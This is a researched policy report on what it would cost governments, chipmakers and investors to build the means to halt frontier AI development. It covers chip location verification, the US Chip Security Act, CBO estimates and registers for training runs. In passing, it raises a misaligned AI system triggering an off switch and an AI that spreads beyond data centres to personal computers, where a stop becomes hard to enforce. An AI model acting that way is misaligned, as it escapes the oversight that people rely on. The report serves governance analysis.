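# The costs of being able to halt AI development, for governments, chipmakers and investors

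## What a capacity to halt AI consists of, and who pays for it

Halt-readiness infrastructure is the legal, institutional and technical means that would let governments stop the training or use of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, at short notice. Companies train these models in large data centres on many thousands of AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. To stop this work, a government needs to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and it needs a way to make them stop and a law specifying who may give the order. No government has all of this. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to build it now, before anyone has decided on a halt. The system would then cost money while standing unused for years, possibly for good. Its existence might also do some economic damage if investors came to see data centres as riskier or if companies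 moved their chips out of its reach.

### The case for building it early

The idea comes mainly from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the infrastructure that a legitimate authority, such as the US government or a coalition of states, would need to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They want it used eventually, for a moratorium that might last decades, because they think the present course of AI development will probably end in human extinction. But they concede that the political will for a halt is missing, so they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open. They argue that people who think these fears overblown could still want the switch, because the monitoring it requires would also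 help against terrorists and rogue states.

The main reason to build the capacity to halt AI before a halt looks necessary is that building it could take years, as MIRI's *Summary* of the argument warned in April 2026. Delay also makes the job harder. There will be more chips to count, in more places, and better algorithms will let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing. Advanced chips now depend on a small number of firms and factories, which gives governments a convenient place to intervene, but other countries may eventually build supply chains of their own.

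Barnett and Scher raise several of the objections themselves. A regime with authoritarian aims could abuse the switch, hackers or even a misaligned AI system could trigger it, and false alarms could be expensive. They propose careful design and shared control among many states, which is more a hope than a detailed plan. They also call it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development in a coordinated way. That may be true in principle, but once someone has to pay for it, agreement will depend a good deal on the cost.

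### The components, and which of them exist

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 interventions, from tracking chip shipments to monitoring individual researchers, and grades each for technological readiness. It grades 15 "high", meaning there is no technological hurdle, 12 "medium", meaning significant work remains, and 8 "low", meaning not even a working prototype exists. The grades are the team's own preliminary judgements from mid-2025. They measure only whether an intervention is technically possible, so periodic inspection of data centres gets a "high" even though no international inspectorate for data centres exists.

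**Finding the chips** comes first, since nobody can inspect or switch off hardware without knowing where it is. Sales records from manufacturers and distributors and on-site counts by inspectors, the low-tech methods, both get a high grade. Chips that report their own location through secure hardware get a low one. Sellers already know their first customers, and export licensing, along with location checks like those in the US Chip Security Act, can show governments part of the rest. But Barnett and Scher still list as an open question how many chips a government could not quickly locate.

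**Registering** chips and training runs turns that knowledge into an up-to-date record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", where "compute" means processing capacity. One author works for the campaign group PauseAI. Chipmakers would report their output and sales to a global registry. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identifier, and a second database would log every change of owner. Large cloud customers would have to prove who they are, as bank customers do. None of these measures operates worldwide.

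Rules for training runs are further along. Regulators can measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and the EU's AI Act already sets a threshold in that unit. A US executive order also set one, but it is no longer in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the MIRI team, would have a coalition led by the US and China cap the FLOP used in training runs and verify the caps by tracking chips.

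**Monitoring use** is the difficult part. The chips that train a dangerous model also do a great deal of ordinary work, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two apart. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this makes AI harder to police than most technologies that states have banned. Cameras, resident inspectors and measurements from outside the machines are feasible now. Barnett and colleagues grade data-centre monitoring "high", but monitoring through software or the chip's own hardware "low". The most ambitious design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that checks every instruction. Al Ramiah and colleagues say it needs several more years of research. Cloud companies already meter their customers' use for billing, but this falls far short of letting a government tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

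**Enforcing a stop** is physically simple as long as the AI stays inside data centres, since an operator can cut the power. It becomes very hard, and may be impossible, once a system has spread to personal computers. For data centres, the legal means of enforcing a stop are weaker than the physical means. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which powers, but leave the question open.

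Other proposals would build the halting mechanism into the chip. Under "offline licensing", a chip would receive a fixed allowance of operations, then shut down or slow drastically until an authority renewed its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version for existing chips could arrive within a year through an update to firmware, the low-level software on the chip, though a well-resourced owner might defeat it. Intel already uses a similar principle in server processors that it sells with features it can activate remotely later.

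In September 2026, chips that will not run without authorisation were still a proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product already on the market from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, which lets a company cut off its own AI agents by blocking their credentials. The product gives governments no control over anyone's training runs. The campaign group ControlAI claims in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments have no infrastructure for responding to an AI crisis, but this overlooks the partial measures described above. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, put it more mildly to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying "We're not there yet" about the ability to verify and enforce a stop, according to openparliament.ca.

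### The missing budget

Neither *Technical Requirements* nor the Pause Button report contains a budget. The Pause Button report comes closest, saying that countries with weak regulators may need international money for verification. No one appears to have published a full estimate of what the infrastructure needed to make a halt possible would cost.

A single price for "the off switch" would mean little, partly because nobody has settled what to build. Barnett and Scher say that plans for an off switch still lack a concrete goal, and they ask what a minimum version would look like, perhaps one that works only inside the United States. A domestic register with a modest staff would be a very different purchase from a worldwide system of sealed supervising processors. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimate that about $50 million a year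 would give ControlAI a concrete chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence, but that money would pay for persuading politicians and the public, not for a register or inspectors.

Any cost estimate would also have to separate the cost of being ready to halt AI development from the cost of halting it. Readiness requires spending on salaries, software and engineering, and causes some inconvenience. A halt would idle equipment, cancel orders and delay any benefits from the next models, and Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. The costs of a halt are far larger than those of readiness, but they arise only if someone orders one.

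The cost of being able to halt AI development can't be fully separated from the cost of halting it. Several measures in these papers would restrict development from the first day, such as quotas on chip production or limits on how many chips an operator may link together, so their cost belongs with that of a partial halt. On the other hand, having the ability to halt creates the risk of doing so by mistake. The cost of readiness should therefore include the cost of a mistaken halt multiplied by its probability, though nobody has a good figure for either.

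### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

Direct costs are the money, staff time and computing performance needed to build and run the infrastructure. Second-order costs come from how firms, investors and states react to it, for instance by charging more for capital, hoarding chips or moving abroad. Both kinds include one-time and annual costs. Even a written rule has running costs. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, expect an expert panel to revise the FLOP thresholds regularly because algorithms keep improving.

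| Cost | Kind | One-off part | Yearly part | Who pays first | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and training runs | Direct | Database, first count of existing chips | Clerks, audits, firms' paperwork | Government and reporting firms | Taxpayers, cloud customers |
| Inspection of data centres | Direct | Recruitment, training, instruments | Salaries, travel, operators' staff time | Government or international agency, and operators | Taxpayers, cloud customers |
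| Controls in or on chips | Direct | Design, security testing | Software upkeep, any lost performance | Chipmaker | Chip buyers and their customers, or the chipmaker's shareholders |
| Dearer capital | Second-order | Fall in share prices on the news | Higher interest and required returns | Data-centre developer | Current shareholders, later cloud customers |
| Stockpiling | Second-order | Early purchases | Storage, ageing of idle chips | Chip buyers | Their shareholders and customers |
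| Relocation | Second-order | Moving or duplicating a site | Dearer power or slower connections | Operators | Customers, and the region that loses the site |

The last column is based on economic reasoning, not measurement. Whoever pays a cost first can often pass it on, and how much they can pass on depends on whether the people they charge have alternatives. A cloud company with more demand than it can serve can add a compliance charge to its prices and lose few customers. If a rival in another country is not subject to the rule, the same company has to absorb the cost, and its shareholders pay. Taxpayers are in a weaker position than customers or shareholders because they cannot take their money elsewhere.

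### Two yardsticks of scale

The cost of being able to halt AI development can be compared with what the industry already spends. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's own forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. Their actual spending for July to September, taken from quarterly results, was a little over $210 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion for the same quarter and close to $750 billion for the year. These totals include some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

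At the midpoint of the range, the four companies spend $730 billion a year, or about $2 billion a day. A readiness system costing $1 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, would equal about 0.14% of that annual spending. By these rough calculations, the direct cost could be large for a government agency but very small relative to the industry's spending.

Second-order costs are less reassuring on the same scale. If the existence of an off switch led investors to demand an extra tenth of a percentage point a year, that risk premium would cost about $730 million a year on 2026 investment alone (again a rough calculation, and the tenth of a point is an assumption). A change in the cost of capital affects companies sooner when they depend on outside money. Business Standard reports that the four companies can no longer pay for their building out of their own earnings, and that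 Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion.

The other comparison is with what protection from AI catastrophe might be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on preventing one death when they write safety rules. On that basis, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, that comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. This figure assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. It might remove very little, so Jones builds a model around how well the spending works.

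In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and at the end of that time a single catastrophe may kill everyone. Its probability depends on x, the amount they have spent:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. In the model, people discount the future by about 1% a year and give no weight to future generations. They should keep spending until the value of the expected life gained from the last dollar equals the value of the consumption given up.

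With those settings, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the runs at least 1% of GDP was worth spending, and in 33.1% the best level was zero. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is a little over two fifths of the four companies' capital spending. The model's results deserve no more trust than a rough calculation.

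In the baseline, the lives that money could save are worth 60% of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies that by the effectiveness of spending over the ten years, which is 5, and gets 3. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar is wasted, so the best amount to spend is zero. The product drops to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective, and it also falls below 1 if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. So a reader who thinks the danger is remote, or that money can't do much about it, can accept the whole framework and still conclude that society should spend nothing.

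Jones is pricing risk reduction in general, and his model doesn't include chip registers or inspectors, but it gives a sense of how little a system for halting AI would have to achieve to justify its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. A system that cost $1 billion a year for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by about three in a million (a rough calculation, without discounting). That threshold is so low that one could argue almost any proposal meets it, which is a reason for caution about the method as much as an argument for the system. The real disagreement is over whether the system would work. If governments built the registers and trained the inspectors but then hesitated until it was too late, the risk would not fall at all.

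Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the type of processor that includes most AI chips, to fund safety research. A government could fund the capacity to halt AI in the same way. Chip buyers would then pay for it instead of general taxpayers, at least until they passed the tax on.

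## The US Chip Security Act and the price of knowing where exported chips are

The US Congress is close to paying for part of the work of finding AI chips, through an export-control bill called the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors present it as a measure against the smuggling of American AI chips to China, not as preparation for a halt. But it would create a routine way to check where chips are and a government record of who holds them, and the infrastructure for a halt needs both. The bill's official price is about $12 million over roughly its first five years, which is low mainly because it leaves out nearly everything companies would have to spend.

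### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, helped introduce a matching bill in the House. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a longer version to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The amendment would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that a company exports. The mechanism would be a reliable way to check that the chip has not gone to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement would also apply when a chip moves from one foreign country to another, or to a new user within a foreign country.

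The permitted mechanisms differ widely. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site and count the chips. A company that is based in the United States, or that the Secretary considers reliable, could periodically certify that it can account for all its chips, provided they stay under secure control through repair and disposal. The chips could answer timed signals from trusted servers, a method called ping-based location verification. The Secretary could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. So an American cloud company running its own data centres in Europe might only have to sign a statement, while a new reseller in Southeast Asia might have to install software and admit inspectors.

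The bill's exclusions matter more to anyone interested in a halt. The bill covers only exports, and Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, or to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, published by a campaign group that supports the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. This is an overstatement, because the bill only says that it does not direct the Secretary to require them, and another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged.

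The bill would also let the Secretary keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and demand this information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards them. That comes close to the chip register that campaigners for a halt want, but it would cover only exported chips. Within two years of enactment, and then yearly for three more years, the department would study whether to strengthen the mechanisms. It would have to consider whether stronger mechanisms would slow the chips or open new security holes, and what they would cost. It could then require exporters to adopt them.

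Congress would get a first analysis of the mechanisms' costs only after passing the law, because the Secretary's initial report is due 210 days after enactment.

On 4 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to put it and two other chip bills into the final defence package, the last approval they needed to be included. Her unnamed sources said the three bills had changed little and expected the package to come out as soon as that week. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

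The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its version. By November, the Senate's version included all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the president signs the package in late December and Huizenga's deadlines survive, the cost analysis would be due around the end of July 2027, draft rules in late September and final rules by the end of that year.

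### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), dated 1 May. CBO expects the bill to create enough extra work for ten full-time employees at BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for exporters without licences and write the required reports for Congress.

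Using information from BIS, CBO estimates that compensation would average $240,000 a year per employee, or $2.4 million a year for ten. Its total for 2026–2031 is $12 million: $1 million in the first year, $2 million in each of the next four and $3 million in the last, all rounded. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, so BIS could receive the new duties without the new staff. CBO also expects a few more companies and people to pay penalties for breaking export law, but the effect on the budget would be less than $500,000 over ten years. CBO's schedule has already slipped, because its first year, fiscal year 2026, ended on 30 September.

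CBO's estimates seem reasonable for the desk work, but its list of tasks includes no visits to foreign data centres. BIS already makes end-use checks abroad, in which officials confirm that the buyer the exporter named has the product. It also uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own admissions. This work strained BIS even before anyone proposed adding to it. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, mentions staffing shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS in April 2026.

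Ten people working 1,800 hours a year each have 18,000 hours between them. If a million covered chips were abroad, a round number chosen only for illustration, the ten could spend about one minute a year checking each chip by hand. The bill can therefore work only if companies do the checking and BIS looks into the exceptions, so companies have to bear most of the cost.

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires CBO to consider only some private costs. CBO reports whether a bill would impose duties on companies that cost more than a yearly threshold, which is $214 million in 2026. Advanced AI chips already need an export licence from BIS, and the law gives exporters no presumption that BIS will grant one. CBO therefore treats any new condition for getting or keeping a licence as part of the terms of a permission, not as a mandate. The definition of a mandate depends on the legal position,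 and a chipmaker that dislikes the tracking requirement is legally free not to export, even though a company with customers all over the world has little practical choice.

The small duty that remains is to answer the department's requests for information. It would fall on some companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence themselves. CBO expects them to have the information at hand and puts the cost below the $214 million threshold. That figure is a ceiling only on the cost of answering those requests, not on the bill's total cost to industry. The estimate does not include the tracking software, the servers that send the signals, the site audits, the staff who follow up failed checks or any lost sales.

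### How a reply puts a limit on distance

Researchers are most interested in ping-based verification, because it needs no travel and uses signals that chips can already send. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains it with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. The method works because no signal can travel faster than light, so a chip can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

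A check goes roughly like this:

1. A "landmark" server, at a place the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
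4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
5. It repeats the exchange and keeps the fastest reply, since the slower ones mostly reflect traffic on the network. Other landmark servers can do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The conversion in the fourth step is

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance, v the speed of the signal and t the time for the round trip. The division by two is there because the signal goes out and back. In optical fibre v is about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows 100 kilometres of distance.

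Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore, roughly 300 kilometres away, gets its fastest reply from the chip after 5 milliseconds. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 kilometres from Singapore. That rules out Guangzhou, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres, which still rules out Guangzhou.

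If the fastest reply instead takes 40 milliseconds, the limit becomes 4,000 kilometres, a circle that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Guangzhou. The chip may be where it should be, behind a slow connection, or it may be in China. A slow reply therefore can't prove that a chip has been moved, although a quick one can show that it hasn't.

The cost therefore depends heavily on the number and placement of the servers. A landmark close to a data centre gets quick replies, which narrow the chip's possible location to a small circle. If the nearest landmark is a thousand kilometres away, even a perfect connection gives a circle too wide to be much use near a border. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data centre walls well and are easy to fake. IAPS argues that timing is harder to falsify and still precise enough for export control, where the question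 is usually which country a chip is in.

### What each method costs

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024) estimates that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

According to Transformer, IAPS also estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. One year of even the smallest network would cost more than twice IAPS's original estimate of under $1 million for several years. The two estimates may cover different things. Transformer gives the lower figure as the cost of the firmware update, which would make the servers a separate cost, and IAPS advised chipmakers to start with the chips most at risk of diversion, which would need fewer landmarks. Transformer also reports that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100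 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers, so a verifier might be able to rent much of the network cheaply. Until someone runs such a system at full size, the higher estimate is safer to plan with.

Even $12.5 million a year comes to only $12.50 per chip when spread over the same hypothetical million chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips sold for $300 million, or up to $37,500 each. On these rough numbers, the landmark network would cost about 0.03% of a chip's price per year.

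*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of methods. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report compares five kinds of check on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: in-person inspection, mailing in chips for inspection, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes pings. Only in-person inspection and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

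The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two methods that passed, modelling the cost of each and the number of diverted chips it would catch. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. That is an unusually strong result for a simulation, though it is only as good as the range of assumptions used. The result ranks the two methods, and the ranking could hold even if both turned out to be much more expensive than expected.

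Each visit by an inspector costs about the same, while a landmark server can check the same chips every hour at almost no extra cost. At an assumed $20,000 per visit, $12.5 million would pay for 625 visits a year, and each would show only where the chips were that day. CSET's *Export Controls* page, which summarises the cost study, still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the pings. Inspectors can investigate cases that the pings have flagged and see things that a timing signal can't show.

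The bill allows company certification, which was not among CSET's five categories. It may well be the cheapest option for a large cloud company, which already has to know what it owns in order to run and insure it. But the government would be relying on the company's word, backed by penalties for lying.

| Item | Figure | Kind of figure | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more staff at BIS | $2.4 million a year, $12 million over 2026–2031 | Official estimate (CBO) | Taxpayers |
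| Answering information requests | Below $214 million a year | Official threshold, not an estimate of the cost (CBO) | Companies in the chip trade |
| Ping software | Under $1 million over several years | Rough estimate by researchers (IAPS) | Chipmaker |
| 100–500 landmark servers | $2.5–12.5 million a year | Rough calculation from IAPS's cost per server | Chipmaker or government |
| Site inspections | Never more detections per dollar than pings | Simulation (CSET) | Exporter, buyer or government |
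| Company certification | Probably small for companies that already count their chips | Reasoning only | Certifying company |

Nobody has measured any of these costs in a working system, but the direct costs would be small even at ten times the estimates. The ten staff and the largest landmark network would together cost about $15 million a year, an amount the four largest cloud companies spend on capital projects in roughly eleven minutes.

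### The industry's objections

Chipmakers have still opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other trade groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a letter that the tracking requirements were burdensome and might cost too much without achieving their purpose, Transformer reports. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and opponents of the bill were still using the phrase in November.

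Huizenga's version of the bill addresses some of these concerns. It gives companies a year to comply, up from 180 days in the original. It also calls for consultation with industry before the Secretary picks any mechanism, and limits the first rules to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. The review would still come after the law passes, not before as the trade groups wanted, but if the Secretary found that no mechanism worked, there would be little to impose.

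Nvidia's own behaviour has weakened the objection that tracking chips isn't feasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it. He gave this account to MIT Technology Review, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays it. He added that the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one man's recollection, and he co-sponsors the bill, so it would count for little by itself.

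In December 2025 Nvidia was demonstrating optional software that uses communication delays to estimate where a chip is, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a service that data-centre operators use to monitor their chips. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, describes how it works. Each data-centre chip leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with that certificate and sends them to an Nvidia server. Nvidia can then compare the result with the site named on the export licence.

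In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence software if they want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. The same week, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about smuggled chips.

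The largest maker of AI chips now requires much of what its trade association had called possibly infeasible. The SIA also speaks for other chipmakers, which may have no equivalent software. TRT World reported that Nvidia built its feature for its Blackwell chips, which have better means of proving their identity, and was still exploring support for older ones. No one outside Nvidia has shown how well Fleet Intelligence would catch a determined smuggler. But Nvidia has already paid to develop the software, so the bill would mostly add the cost of extending it, defending it against tampering and reporting the results. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer from the same week, says the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia but gives no amount.

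The objection about trust is harder to answer, because it concerns how customers might react. Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to an American company or agency, and Chinese regulators have already asked whether Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI.

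Opponents cite the satellite industry as a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a congressman who voted for the 1998 measure and came to regret its effects, warns that chip buyers could likewise avoid American products.

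The comparison fits only partly, because the satellite rules put a product that had been fairly easy to export under a regime made for weapons. Advanced AI chips already need licences, and tracking would add a condition to sales that BIS has approved. Buyers also need another supplier to switch to. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, but US controls had already partly closed that market to Nvidia. The figures therefore don't show that a cloud company in Malaysia or Poland would give up Nvidia's chips over a location check. Nvidia's new terms for foreign neoclouds should provide better evidence, since these customers now have to accept the software or look for another supplier.

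If some did leave, the loss could easily exceed all the direct costs. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, by Eastland's account. One per cent of that is $24 million, twice CBO's total for the period to 2031. Huizenga's text allows for this danger. The Secretary would have to assess every year how foreign chips compare with American ones, and could waive the requirements if they met all three conditions: they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security, and left a problem with foreign chips that other export powers couldn't solve. Those conditions are strict, and the Secretary would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

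Tracking might also gain chipmakers some sales. IAPS argues that if governments could check on individual chips, they would have less need for bans and licence rules that cover entire countries. Huizenga's text asks the Secretary to consider relaxing such rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. Access to a new market could be worth far more to a chipmaker than the cost of the software, but that access would depend on BIS loosening its rules, which the bill does not require.

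### Security and the limits of a location check

Some critics worry more about security than sales. A function that answers outside signals gives attackers another target, and a central record of where the world's best chips are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. Supporters reply that a ping requires neither. A ping can be used to estimate roughly how far away the chip is, but it reveals nothing about the data on it, and the bill does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. This answers the charge of spying fairly well, but it doesn't remove the ordinary risk that new software contains mistakes, which is presumably why the bill calls for a study of new vulnerabilities.

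It is also unclear whether the checks can be trusted, because timing proves only that something holding the chip's secret key replied quickly enough. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. It proposes identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that they would still be a cheap deterrent, especially for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to keep falsifying the location of many thousands of chips at once. That seems right for export control, where it helps just to make smuggling slower and more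 expensive. Enforcing a halt would require more reliable checks, since even one large hidden cluster might be enough to defeat the halt.

A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or cut off by a network fault. Huizenga's text allows companies reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before they have to report a failure. Even so, if one chip in a thousand failed without explanation each month, a million chips would produce 1,000 cases a month, or 100 for each of the ten employees in CBO's estimate, who would also have other duties. The failure rate and chip count are invented, but a flow of false alarms is likely, and the estimate has no line item for investigating them.

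The most important limit of location tracking is that it doesn't show how a chip is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The reported location would be the same in both cases. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in foreign data centres without moving any chips, a practice Congress is dealing with separately. The article's point about use holds even if tracking works, though its conclusion that tracking is not feasible at scale looks too strong after Nvidia's recent moves.

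Chips already abroad are another gap. The requirement would cover them only when they moved to another country or user, although the Secretary could ask where they were and add them to the record.

### What a domestic halt would need beyond this

A halt inside the United States would have to cover domestic chips, which the bill leaves out. The same software and the same kind of landmark server could check chips in Virginia as well as in Malaysia, probably for a few million dollars more a year if IAPS's cost per server is about right. But export officials only want to know whether a chip has left a permitted country, and locating it to within a circle 500 kilometres wide is often enough for that. An official enforcing a halt would need the building's address, the operator's name and some idea of what the chips were doing. Company certification and a register would supply the address and the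 name better than pings could, but finding out what the chips were doing would take inspectors or some way of monitoring the work itself.

The bill also would not enable the government to shut down chips, and it does not say who could order a halt. If a check showed that someone had diverted a chip, BIS could investigate and seek penalties, but the chip would keep running. Foster plans to propose operating licences for advanced chips next year, which would go much further.

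Extending the checks to domestic chips would also change CBO's cost estimate. Companies don't need an export licence to run chips at home, so Congress could not attach the tracking requirement to an existing licence. It would have to impose the requirement on private companies directly, and CBO would have to count the software, audit and staff costs that it could leave out of its estimate for the export bill.

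## Registers and reporting rules for models and computing clusters

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it or what they are training. The simplest way to find out is to make companies tell the government. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed two such rules, one on large training runs and computing clusters and the other on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. Neither appears to have taken effect, but the department had to estimate the cost of both, and its figures suggest that the paperwork would be cheap for any company able to train a frontier model. The laws that governments have passed since then collect less of the information needed for a halt.

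### The proposed rule on training runs and clusters

In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies email it every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to within six months. Anyone acquiring or building a very large cluster would have to do the same. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model) and what its safety tests had found. The company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have to file every quarter until it had reported nothing new for seven quarters in a row.

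The rule covered a cluster if its theoretical peak exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and fast network links joined its machines. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month (both figures are rough calculations). The executive order behind the rule directed Commerce to collect the location and total computing power of each cluster. An official enforcing a halt would want similar information, and the six-month notice would have given the government time to act before a run began.

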